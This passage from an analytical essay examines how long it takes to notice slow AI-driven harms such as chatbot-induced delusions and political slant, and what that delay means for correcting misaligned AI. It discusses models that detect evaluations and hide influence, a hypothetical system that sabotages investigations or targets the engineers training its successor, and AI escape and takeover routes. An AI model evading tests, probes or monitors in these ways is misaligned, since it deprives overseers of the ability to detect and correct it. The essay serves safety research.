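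Lopez agreed that many users acted out of altruism and curiosity, and that some of the relationships were harmless friendships. But Lopez didn't think good motives settled the matter, since a host can be happy and still come to harm. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, offers a third view, in which the parasite is the pattern of ideas that spreads through both people and models. It argues that a persona could therefore be sincerely friendly and still help spread something harmful.

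The commenter's interpretation explains the users' behaviour better because it identifies a reason for them to act. It is also somewhat reassuring about detection, because people who believe they have found a new form of life tend to tell others, though users under subtler influence would have nothing to announce.

### What supports each adjustment

Eight differences between the chatbots of 2025 and a stronger system could change how much warning people get.

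| Difference | Effect on warning | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The influence avoids recognisable extremes | Less | Mostly argument |
| The system behaves differently when tested | Less | Evidence that models detect tests, argument that they would hide influence |
| Users like the influence | Less | Evidence |
| The influence weakens the judgement needed to notice it | Less | Some evidence for individuals, argument for whole societies |
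| One model leaves a common signature | More | Evidence |
| Logs exist | More | Evidence, if someone with access looks |
| Investigators can probe internal states | More | Evidence from three open-weight models |
| Capable AI helps investigators | More | Some evidence, with doubts about reliability |

### Reasons to expect less warning

People noticed chatbot-related delusions because the cases were extreme, and OpenAI now tests for such cases. If this testing helps eliminate the worst cases but a milder influence on everyone else remains, the alarming stories will stop while the influence continues. A developer could cause this unintentionally by fixing whatever gets into the news.

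*Persona Parasitology* reaches a similar conclusion from biology. A parasite that depends on a long relationship with its host does better if it doesn't disable the host, so personas that last should tend to do milder harm. Attempts to suppress them should favour personas that are better camouflaged. Under the essay's proposed test, it would be evidence against strong selection if spiral personas in late 2026 still had much the same themes and the same kind of user. The argument rests on analogy until somebody checks this by repeating Lopez's search on recent accounts.

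Restraint also has a drawback for the system, which may take years to change much if it never pushes anyone hard. That gives people more time to notice. But as the polling calculations showed, the extra time helps much less when opinion is also drifting for other reasons.

Tests could also miss a system's attempts to influence users. GPT-6 Astra often detects that someone is evaluating it. A system with a hidden goal of influencing users would plausibly stop trying during a test, though this is an inference.

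Even a model that doesn't recognise it is being tested can pass a test that misses the problem. Companies commonly check for political bias by asking a model to argue each side of an issue. The six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested were nearly perfect at this, but all six were more one-sided when a user wanted advice, which a company relying on the usual check would have missed.

Influence should be easier to test for discreetly than hacking, though. To test whether a model will break into a company, an auditor has to build a fake company, which the model may notice, but a request for advice looks the same whoever sends it. Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 real political conversations with ChatGPT and gave the users' questions to five newer models. Three other AI models judged which replies leaned liberal or conservative. The newer models' replies all leaned more liberal than the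 originals, by between 1 and 17 percentage points. This kind of test wouldn't catch a system that waited to influence a user until it had talked with them for months, because an auditor can't easily fake such a long history.

The evidence that people like being influenced is stronger. In a study by Röttger and colleagues, writers approved text that misrepresented them in ways they had said they didn't want, even after a warning. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, its users campaigned successfully to bring it back. In both cases, the people best placed to see the influence defended it. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update within days because users complained, but a popular influence produces few complaints, and user ratings will make it look like an improvement. Popularity also slows correction once someone notices the problem, because fixing it loses the company customers.

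### Influence that weakens judgement

The most worrying possibility is that influence could damage people's ability to notice it. This can happen simply in one person, as when Jacob Irwin took his doubts about his sanity to ChatGPT and it reassured him. Someone who relies on a chatbot for a second opinion has no independent check on it.

Some experiments support this. Pradhan and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic AI made people more dependent on it. Knowing about an influence also doesn't seem to give much protection from it. In an experiment they cite, telling people that a system was sycophantic changed what they thought of it, but didn't reliably reduce how much it influenced them.

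For a whole society, the argument has more steps. Journalists, pollsters and researchers also use AI, and might ask it which problems deserve attention. A model could also do worse work on research meant to detect its influence. Röttger and colleagues found that readers formed more uniform impressions from AI-assisted paragraphs than from human ones on 22 of 29 measures. If nearly everyone wrote with AI, people could lose their sense of what is normal, because confident and slightly extreme opinions would seem ordinary and there would be little unassisted writing to compare them with.

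A simple model shows why this could matter more than the other adjustments. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that somebody notices a slow influence. If that chance never changes, somebody will almost certainly notice eventually, after about 20 months on average. Now suppose the influence also wears down people's judgement, so that the monthly chance *h* shrinks by a fraction *k* every month. The probability that nobody ever notices is roughly

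e^(−*h* ÷ *k*).

| Monthly decline in the chance of noticing (*k*) | Probability that nobody ever notices |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 8% |
| 5% | 37% |
| 10% | 61% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Most obstacles to detection lengthen the delay, but the erosion of judgement can make it permanent if judgement declines fast enough compared with the chance of noticing.

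Nobody has measured *k*, and it could be zero. Judgement doesn't fail everywhere at once, because some people hardly use chatbots and others use a rival product. Irwin's mother saw that something was wrong even though he couldn't. People also recover, and Lopez found users who had done so, most often because the AI had told them a lie too blatant to believe. New observers keep arriving, and some, such as lawyers and competitors, have good reasons to look for faults. A society's judgement would have to erode despite all of this, and so far the evidence concerns only individuals.

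### Reasons to expect more warning

Any slant in a model tends to recur across a million conversations because they all come from the same network, whereas a million human salespeople would each mislead customers in their own way. In Pradhan and colleagues' test, all six of Grok's replies about student debt opened with "No", whichever way the user leaned. The three models that Röttger and colleagues tested distorted writers in the same direction on 18 of 20 rating scales.

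An investigator can look for a slant by questioning the model directly, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with Grok, without access to anyone's private chats. Personalised influence could make a slant harder to detect, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the individual made them less than half a point more persuasive on average. Varying its message would therefore help a system hide its influence but add little to its persuasiveness.

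The signature is harder to see when every model has it, because comparing rival products won't reveal it. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three open-weight models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and all three moved towards the positions of strong Democrats. To detect a shared slant like this, investigators need an outside standard, such as the same people's unassisted writing.

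Strong persuasion may leave a different trace, a rise in false claims that an investigator could look for. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims that their models had made and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. But a more capable system might learn to mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention.

With logs, a company can search for past incidents as well as current ones. Anthropic found its earlier break-ins this way once it had a reason to look. Influence is harder to search for because the text doesn't show how it affected the reader. Shen and colleagues tried nine measures from existing tools for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Only one, a general rating of persuasiveness, was related to how much people's beliefs changed, and it explained under 2% of the variation. The other eight were no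 better than chance. Nobody has central logs for models that users run on their own computers, where some spiral personas could end up if companies block them.

The internal evidence is more promising because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. To test whether the pattern their probe had picked up affected the advice, Pradhan and colleagues shifted the network's internal values in the opposite direction while it wrote. The replies changed sides in two of the three models, and Qwen's average score went from +1.29 to −1.76. Shifting the values by the same amount in a random direction had little effect. The original intervention changed almost nothing when the researchers requested an argument for one side, so the models' own positions seem to influence their advice but not the arguments they write on request.

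That is useful to a developer who already suspects something. To train the probe, the researchers had to choose the questions and find out the model's position on each, so they couldn't have used it to discover an aim that nobody had thought of. The probe may also have picked up something broader than agreement with the user. Strong shifts garbled about half of Ministral's replies. Outsiders can't probe Grok, GPT or Claude without their developers' help, and a capable misaligned system might learn to hide what a probe is meant to detect.

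AI can also do much of the reading. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o read each conversation and predicted how far the person's belief would move. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the real changes, far better than the manipulation detectors. It may have done well partly because it knew the person's first rating, since someone who starts at 95 can hardly move up. GPT-4o also tended to underestimate how much people changed, so an investigator who relied on it could underestimate the problem.

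Using AI to investigate AI is less reliable if both models share the same faults. Lopez did the whole search by hand in case an AI assistant sabotaged it. That was probably overcautious for a study of Reddit posts, and searching millions of conversations by hand would be impossible. A better precaution is to use models from several companies and have people check a random sample of the results.

### Who wants the influence

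How these adjustments balance depends on whether anyone is trying to hide the influence. Nobody seems to have intended the distortion in AI-assisted writing, and Lopez thinks the spiral personas most likely arose without malice. An unintended slant doesn't change or lose its signature when somebody tests for it. The main obstacles to noticing it are that users like it and that companies may test for something else. If researchers look for unintended influence with the methods they now have, they could find it sooner than the delusions were found.

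Influence that a developer or operator wants is harder to expose, because the company controls the logs and the internal values. It could also give auditors a version of the model with less of that influence. The hidden aims in Shen and colleagues' study took only a few lines of instructions, so very few employees would need to know about them. Outsiders can still question the public product, and employees can talk to journalists.

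The developer of a misaligned system would want to find its influence and would have every tool available, but the system might recognise tests, avoid extremes and interfere with the investigation. The case for expecting less warning is strongest here in theory, but it also has the least evidence. Lopez considered whether spiral personas were a first attempt at a takeover and thought an accident more likely. The experiments on hidden aims don't settle the question either, because the researchers supplied the aim.

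To move public opinion, a misaligned system would have to push in the same direction in a very large number of conversations, and investigators can detect that consistency. It could avoid this by influencing only a few people with unusual power, such as the engineers who decide how to train its successor. A few dozen conversations would leave too little data for a statistical test, and the people involved might think they had just received good advice. This kind of influence could give even less warning than a small push on millions of users.

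## What the delay does to the argument about second chances

How much a late discovery matters depends on how long the damage can be undone. An 11-month delay matters little if the damage stays reversible for decades, but it is disastrous if the damage becomes permanent after six months. The chatbot case therefore has little bearing on a sudden AI takeover. It matters most for a slow loss of control, where the main reason for optimism is that people would have time to notice.

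### One critical try

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to wear out. Its designers had expected faults that no one could fix in person, so they had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to manage the battery better. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander couldn't receive another, and NASA never regained contact.

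Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, uses the story to argue that a way of correcting mistakes doesn't turn a one-shot problem into an ordinary one, because a mistake can disable the means of correction. (Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It* with Nate Soares. ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.)

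Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from earlier systems, but he objects that they can experiment safely only on AI too weak to kill them, and must then hope that the results hold for AI that isn't. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, because a thief would know to wait for the billion. Being able to recover from many smaller mistakes along the way doesn't help either. A start-up can redesign its shoes as often as it likes and still have only one chance to succeed before its money runs out.

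He also cites NASA's Mars Observer and France's Maginot Line. Mars Observer probably exploded because fuel vapours had built up undetected in its pipes during an 11-month flight. France built the Maginot Line on the lessons of the First World War, and expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes. The Germans came through too fast for the French to respond. So NASA lost one spacecraft because it couldn't send a correction and another because it couldn't see the problem, while France misjudged how long it had. Attempts to correct slow influence by AI could fail in any of these ways.

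The argument also needs a reason to expect failure, because having only one try isn't alarming in itself. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try too, since the water might be poisoned. But that is so unlikely that nobody needs to worry.

### What earlier failures can teach

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky often conflates this with a different claim, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot that way.

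Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, made a similar criticism and restated it in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. In his view, each new level of AI capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and working with weaker systems first can substantially reduce that chance. How much it helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how closely those systems resemble the next ones.

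Yudkowsky agrees that people can learn something, and Christiano and Marks agree that some failures would be final. They disagree mainly about how much of what people learn will carry over, and none of them offers a way to measure it. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It* also notes that the book leaves open what happens before the first superhuman system.

Some lessons from the chatbot case should carry over well to stronger models. Training a model on users' approval tends to produce flattery, and probably would in a stronger model too. Knowing which symptoms to look for is less useful, because companies and hospitals now watch for grandiose delusions, which a stronger system might never cause.

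Slow detection also uses up the time Marks is counting on. If a company replaces its model every 12 months and takes 11 months to discover how the current one is harming people, it has one month left to study the problem before the next one arrives.

Christiano himself is not especially optimistic about this. He thinks companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He also thinks there may be no "fire alarm" that produces a consensus about the danger. GPT-4o fits this pattern, because it was popular during the months when it reinforced some users' delusions.

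### Four routes to a takeover

Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the first time AI systems could disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four ways they could be in that position. The last column of the table is a rough judgement of how much time people would have once an attempt began.

| Route | What would happen | Time to notice and correct |
|---|---|---|
| One system | A single AI takes over without help from other AIs | Little or none |
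| Coordinated group | Several AIs agree to act together and succeed | Little, unless someone discovers the plan |
| Uncoordinated, over a short period | Many AIs seek power at about the same time, for example because a war has made everyone vulnerable | Days or weeks |
| Uncoordinated, over a long period | AIs seek power one after another, without a common plan | Months or years |

He thinks people could prevent a single AI from taking over by making sure that none ever becomes powerful enough to do it alone. Preventing a coordinated takeover is harder, because the obvious defence against one powerful AI is to use others, which might join it. Cutting off communication between AIs could help, but they could still all seize the same opportunity independently.

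Carlsmith thinks the slow, uncoordinated route is easier to avoid than the fast one because people have more time to respond. In his example, one AI escapes from a laboratory and starts copying itself onto servers in one country, and later another AI does the same elsewhere. If the escapes are six months apart instead of a few days, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins.

A detection lag of 11 months would undermine the argument about second chances. Suppose an AI escapes every six months, and each escape takes 11 months to notice and another three to contain. Each escape then lasts 14 months, so on average 14 ÷ 6, or about 2.3, are under way at any time. If people noticed each escape after one month, the average would be 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.7. Either average would grow if escapes became more frequent.

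The 11-month estimate for delusions may be too pessimistic for escapes, which leave definite traces. Anthropic took about three months to discover one of Claude's break-ins and seven to discover another. But those models weren't trying to hide. The 11-month estimate is also a better guide than these break-ins to influence that leaves no such traces.

For the other three routes, the delay matters mainly before the attempt. If weaker models have already shown a tendency to seek power, people need to notice it before someone builds a model that could succeed.

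### The timing condition

People get a second chance only if

time to notice + time to agree + time to fix < time until the harm is irreversible,

with both sides counted from when the harm began.

People noticed the pattern of delusions about 11 months after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and OpenAI announced its main improvements six months later, for a total of about 17 months. Little of that time went to reaching agreement, because OpenAI could change its product without asking anyone. Nothing could be done for the users who died, but society as a whole was never close to losing the ability to correct the problem.

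A harm that involves many institutions would take longer to fix. Suppose chatbots gradually persuade town councils to let AI set their budgets, and the change becomes irreversible when the last employees who could do the work themselves have left. Suppose also that once people notice, councils and governments need 12 months to agree on a response and another 12 to train new staff. The table compares a case where the change becomes irreversible after 60 months with one where it does so after 30. The times to notice are the low, middle and high estimates for chatbot delusions, and all the other durations are invented.

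| Months to notice | Total months to correct | If irreversible after 60 months | If irreversible after 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | In time, with 35 to spare | In time, with 5 to spare |
| 11 | 35 | In time, with 25 to spare | 5 months too late |
| 29 | 53 | In time, with 7 to spare | 23 months too late |

The councils succeed even on the longest estimate if they have 60 months. With only 30, they fail on the middle estimate, but noticing ten months sooner would have let them succeed.

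Measuring the lag in model generations can also be useful. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 15 months, so the 11-month lag was about 0.7 of a generation. The same lag would be 1.8 generations if a company replaced its main model every six months, and 3.7 if it did so every three months. The councils' 35-month response would take 2.3 generations at the slowest of these rates and nearly 12 at the fastest.

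This matters if the danger depends on how capable the models are. Faster progress would then bring the point of no return closer, but councils and courts would act no faster. By the time people understood what one model had done, they might be dealing with a very different one. A new model can also fix a problem before anyone has understood it, as GPT-5 may partly have done, but nobody can rely on that.

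The condition is hard to apply. The first fix may fail, as OpenAI's did in April 2025, and people then need time to notice the failure. Nobody knows where the point of no return is, so people could also pass it while everything still seemed fine.

### Gradual disempowerment

None of Carlsmith's routes quite covers a loss of control in which no AI seeks power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how that could happen. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. In the United States, for example, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and governments everywhere need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did most of the work and taxes on AI companies funded the state, governments would have less reason to keep their citizens content. Some oil-rich states already depend less on their citizens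 in this way.

Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce each other. Companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could use the money to lobby against restrictions. If the government taxed AI to support the unemployed, people would become more dependent on a government that had less need of them. Competition would also push companies and countries to give AI more control, because those that kept humans in charge might lose to those that didn't.

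The paper considers the objection that people would notice and stop this, and answers "not necessarily". The economy might be growing fast and people getting richer, so the usual indicators would look excellent. Societies also need time to develop what the paper calls cultural "antibodies" to new technologies, as they slowly have to spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction. AI might create new problems faster than people can learn to resist the old ones.

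Chatbots offer a small test of that idea. People learned to recognise the delusions in about a year, which is quick by the standards of social media. Emotional dependence is a worse sign, because OpenAI took years to study a problem its staff had foreseen. Dependence is also closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because they expect people to welcome endlessly patient and affectionate AI companions.

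Gradual disempowerment also makes the timing condition harder to meet, because each month of delay makes the eventual correction slower. Suppose the town councils need 24 months to agree and fix the problem, plus half a month for every month before they notice it. The extra time is needed because experienced staff leave and more of the budget comes to depend on AI. If the councils notice after 11 months, the total rises from 35 months to 40.5, which is still within the 60 available. If they notice after 29 months, it rises from 53 to 67.5, which is too late. The deadline for noticing moves from month 36 to month 24.

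In the extreme case, people lose any way to correct the problem, as NASA did with Viking 1. Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual disempowerment could damage the mechanisms people normally use to change course. For example, citizens might keep the right to vote while politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws are possible.

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts like this one underestimate how strongly people push back. He points out that Kulveit and colleagues describe plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse and none that slows it down. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, as when the Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812. Jedlička sees early signs of such resistance in screenwriters' 2023 demands for protection from AI, hunger strikes, and attempts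 to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data.

He also expects people to disagree about AI companions. Some will become attached to them and defend them, while others will resist them because they feel the technology threatens their freedom. People reacted to GPT-4o in both ways, as families complained about it and users campaigned to bring it back.

Resistance should shorten the time it takes to notice a problem, but noticing may not lead to a correction. The Luddites knew what threatened them, but factory owners kept installing machines. Kulveit and colleagues predict that AI surveillance and policing will make protest less effective. People also resist only when they feel they are losing something, and a voter whose opinions have shifted slightly feels no loss to protest, unlike a worker whom AI has replaced.

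Jedlička's point about differences between countries may be more useful here. He expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China because their laws and institutions differ. A country that adopted it slowly would give the others a point of comparison, which people usually lack when a change is gradual. The comparison would be rough, since countries differ in many other ways.

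He doesn't claim that resistance will succeed. Societies have often corrected their mistakes with technology, but he warns that this record could reflect survivorship bias. He also accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

### Did people get a second chance with chatbots?

The chatbot case can be read as showing that second chances exist and that people used this one. Relatives and users noticed the problem, reporters and lawyers took up their complaints, and OpenAI changed its product. In tests designed to provoke flattery, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less than 6% of the time, down from 14.5%, according to an OpenAI announcement quoted in If Anyone Builds It. People also remained able to correct the problem throughout. They could complain freely, and OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and could replace it at any time.

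On the opposite reading, this was an easy test. Society could survive the harm, and frightened families and bizarre transcripts made it visible. Success with a harm like that is little evidence of how society would handle one that is neither survivable nor visible.

A rough calculation supports the second view. Suppose people are either good at catching every kind of slow harm from AI or catch only the conspicuous kinds, and both seem equally likely at first. Say they would have a 95% chance of eventually catching something like chatbot delusions in the first case and an 80% chance in the second. Learning that they caught it raises the probability that they are good at catching every kind from 50% to only 54%. If they had missed it, the probability would have fallen to 20%. The starting percentages are guesses, but catching a harm is weak evidence whenever people were likely to catch it in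 both cases.

How long people took to notice the harm is more informative than the fact that they noticed it. If people were good at catching slow harms, they should have caught one this strange sooner than 11 months after GPT-4o's release, unless hardly anyone was harmed until the spring of 2025. But few people were looking for it then, and many are now.

The reassuring reading is more convincing about what happens after people notice a harm. OpenAI made large changes within months, despite opposition from some users, and didn't need to solve any deep scientific problem first. This is evidence that a company can correct a diffuse harm when the harm is public and the company still controls its model.

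### Unintended behaviour and patches

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different lesson from AI-induced psychosis, one that hardly depends on how much harm it caused. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that it shows models behaving in ways that no developer intended and that developers struggled to stop. They find this more worrying because the same models can explain why nobody should flatter a person who is losing touch with reality.

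The argument uses the example of a man called John, who agrees that this sort of flattery is dangerous but does it to his vulnerable friends anyway. Nobody should give John much power, even if he is kind to everybody else and his friends might have become ill anyway. Doubts about base rates therefore do little to weaken the argument, which would hold even if chatbots had caused no additional psychosis.

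Flattery is a fairly unsurprising result of training a model on approval. OpenAI had rewarded replies that users liked, and it got them, so the case is weak evidence for the alien drives that Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to the models. It still supports their narrower claim that a developer can end up with behaviour it didn't want.

They also cite months of failed attempts to stop the flattery as evidence that companies can't control their models. But OpenAI hadn't made full use of its own detection tools, so some of the failure was probably due to lack of effort. It therefore provides little evidence of what would happen if a company tried harder.

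In August 2025 they predicted that companies would eventually reduce the psychosis problem, but with patches that hide its cause without removing it. This is hard to test, because they could dismiss any improvement as another patch. A fairer test would be to check whether training a model not to flatter distressed users also changes related behaviour that the training didn't target. Pradhan and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence that it may not, because GPT-5.6 Terra, which OpenAI released well after its October 2025 changes, still mostly reinforced users' political views. But siding with someone on taxes is a much milder fault than encouraging a delusion, and the two may have different causes.

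If they are right about patches, training that removed only the most extreme cases would also remove the evidence that led people to notice the problem, much as the Viking update cut off the means of repair.

### When people notice a harm but don't treat it as a warning

A second chance to fix chatbots is not the same as a warning about more dangerous AI. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, lists AI-induced psychosis among the signs that people have met with "a collective shrug". The list also includes models that cheated on programming tasks and models that tried to blackmail people in laboratory tests.

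Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the fire to its probable cause and redesign it, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. They argue that when a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

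They also doubt that a bigger shock would help. The possibility that a laboratory leak caused COVID-19, which killed millions of people, didn't lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. In terms of the timing condition, people noticed the danger but never agreed on what to do. Any AI disaster that people survive will probably involve a fairly weak system, so companies could blame the criminals who misused it or argue that the answer is smarter AI.

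"Shrug" is too harsh a word for the response to chatbot delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares used it in August 2025, before OpenAI announced its October changes or faced the November lawsuits. But those changes concerned how chatbots treat distressed users, not whether companies should build more capable systems.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) gives eight criteria that an event must meet to bring about effective action against superintelligence, and uses them to assess possible pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks. The same criteria give a mixed result for chatbot delusions.

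| Criterion | Chatbot delusions | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to occur | They occurred | Pass |
| Early enough to act on | Companies could still change their models | Pass |
| Visceral | Families described deaths and long hospital stays | Pass |
| Sudden | Cases accumulated over months | Fail |
| Unexpected | Most people were surprised, though one psychiatrist had predicted it | Uncertain |
| Blamed on AI | News reports blamed chatbots, though doctors are less sure | Pass |
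| Creates hostility to AI development | People were angry with OpenAI, but many users wanted GPT-4o back | Uncertain |
| A response is ready | Companies could improve tests and replies, which helps only with this harm | Uncertain |

Diffuse harms will nearly always fail the test of suddenness. The essay calls this problem "frog boiling", because people get used to each small change before the next.

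Holly Elmore proposes a stricter test in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. An event works as a warning if people already know it would confirm that AI is dangerous, can recognise it quickly, and can tell from it what to do next. Before 2025, hardly anyone had said that seeing chatbot users become delusional would change their mind about superintelligence, so when the cases appeared, people could treat them as a problem with one product. *Warning shots*, an essay on how societies respond to danger, adds that people may have become worse at recognising warnings because the quality of public information has declined.

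*Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful. Early arguments about AI safety often assumed that things would go from apparently fine to hopeless without any useful warning. The essay considers this less plausible now that AI has proved good at some things and bad at others, because such a system may well fail visibly before it can do irreversible damage. Its main criticism is that almost nobody is planning how to respond to an ambiguous warning.

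That kind of preparation could make up for a slow discovery. In the version of the town council example with 30 months available, the councils took 11 months to notice the problem and acted five months too late. If they had decided in advance what evidence would make them act, and so needed two months to agree instead of 12, they would have finished in 25 months, with five to spare.

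## Choosing measurements that would shorten the delay

A plan for responding to a harm saves time only after someone notices it. To notice it sooner, people have to start measuring before they know anything is wrong. AI companies are well placed to do this because they hold the chatbot conversations, and in January 2026 a team led by Anthropic researchers showed how a company could search them.

### A search of 1.5 million conversations

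Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation might leave users with less control over their own lives:

- Reality distortion: Claude might give someone false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
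- Value judgement distortion: the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions, or sends messages that Claude wrote word for word.

To protect privacy, AI models did nearly all the reading. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and kept about 110,000. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated each of these from "none" to "severe" and described what had happened. Software grouped similar descriptions, and the researchers read summaries of the groups.

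Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three, at 7.6 per 10,000 conversations. At that rate, Sharma and colleagues note, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The other two kinds of severe potential each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development, so a company could find more cases by sampling personal topics more heavily.

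Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look further back, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but the rise took several months, which a new model alone would not explain. More of the later conversations were about risky topics, though the rate also rose within those topics. The people giving ratings may also have changed. As Claude made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people would have complained about them, leaving a larger share of ratings from people in personal difficulty.

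Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which they had clearly come to believe something false. Approval was well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't fit their own values, often because they had sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it. Ratings can therefore help a company find harms that people regret, but a company that relies on them would count harms people don't recognise as successes.

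### What the search could miss

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately. Someone who asked for a little reassurance every night for six months would appear in the data as about 180 mild conversations. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend assessing whole histories of use because a system can pass every check of a single exchange while the risk builds across sessions. They are especially concerned about chatbots with memory, which can store a false idea in one conversation and treat it as established in the next.

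The main figures also measure potential harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted action in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended.

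The results cover one company's chatbot, and other chatbots behave differently and attract different people. The researchers also chose their categories in advance, so the first model would probably have discarded an unfamiliar kind of harm before anyone saw it. Grouping the descriptions left some room for surprises. For example, a search for users who treated Claude as their master also turned up users who made Claude call *them* "Master", though this was very close to what the researchers were already looking for.

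It is also unclear how many of the flagged conversations were false alarms. One person rated 50 conversations in seven categories, and Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is good enough to compare topics, but it is weak evidence of how often Opus would call a harmless conversation severe, because the researchers had deliberately included many severe cases. Even if Opus had made no mistakes on 50 harmless conversations, its true false-positive rate could have been as high as 6%. Showing that the rate was below one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 harmless conversations with no mistakes.

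A false-positive rate of one in 1,000 would produce ten false alarms per 10,000 conversations, more than the 7.6 that the search found. The actual false-positive rate must have been lower, but errors could still account for much of the 7.6.

### How much data a company needs

Suppose a serious harm appears in 1.0 of every 10,000 conversations before an update and 1.2 afterwards. With the standards used for the opinion polls (80% power and 5% significance), the number of conversations needed from each period is

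(2.8 ÷ 0.00002)² × (0.00010 + 0.00012) ≈ 4.3 million.

A service with 100 million conversations a day collects that many in about an hour. A companion app with a million a month would need more than four months of data from before the update and another four from after it.

This calculation assumes that the classifier never makes a mistake. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it will flag about 11.0 per 10,000 before the update and 11.2 after it, and ten of every 11 flags will be false. The random variation in all those false alarms makes the real increase harder to see:

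(2.8 ÷ 0.00002)² × (0.00110 + 0.00112) ≈ 44 million.

The company now needs ten times as much data, though a large service would still collect it in half a day. The false-positive rate may also change, which is a worse problem.

| Classifier | Flags per 10,000 before | Flags per 10,000 after | Conversations needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 1.0 | 1.2 | 4.3 million |
| Misses 12% of real cases | 0.88 | 1.06 | 4.9 million |
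| Wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 44 million |
| Wrongly flags 1.00 in 1,000, then 1.02, with no real change in harm | 11.0 | 11.2 | No number is enough |

Someone who sees only the flags can't tell the last two rows apart. False alarms could easily rise by 2% if, for example, more people started using the chatbot to write thrillers about government plots. More data would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. Missed cases matter less, as long as the classifier misses the same share in both periods. The 12% in the table is roughly the share of moderate and severe conversations that Haiku wrongly discarded in one of Sharma and colleagues' checks.

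Reviewers could remove the false alarms by reading the flagged conversations. With 4.3 million conversations from each period, there would be about 9,500 flags in total. Reading them at six minutes each would take 950 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. The company should shuffle the two periods together so that reviewers don't know which conversations came after the update. Reviewers also make mistakes, and the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI often disagreed. Some users would reasonably object to a stranger reading their conversations.

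Privacy also limits how far back a company can search. If it deletes old conversations, it can't check them for a harm identified a year later. One compromise is to keep a small random sample under strict controls. If a service with 100 million conversations a day kept one in 1,000, it would keep about three million a month, enough to detect the increase in this example by comparing six-week periods.

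### Four methods that cover different gaps

Even a perfect search of the logs would miss most of what happens to users after they close the chat.

| Method | What it can detect | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout group | Effects of an update on anything measured in both groups | Low for logs, higher for surveys | Misses faults that both versions share |
| Panel of users and non-users | Slow changes in people's health, habits and opinions | High, and lasts for years | Users may have differed from non-users anyway |
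| Advice audit | A slant in what a model recommends | Low | Doesn't measure effects on people |
| Pooled counts | Rare harms, and harms common to several products | Modest, but companies have to cooperate | Companies may count differently or undercount |

#### Holdout groups

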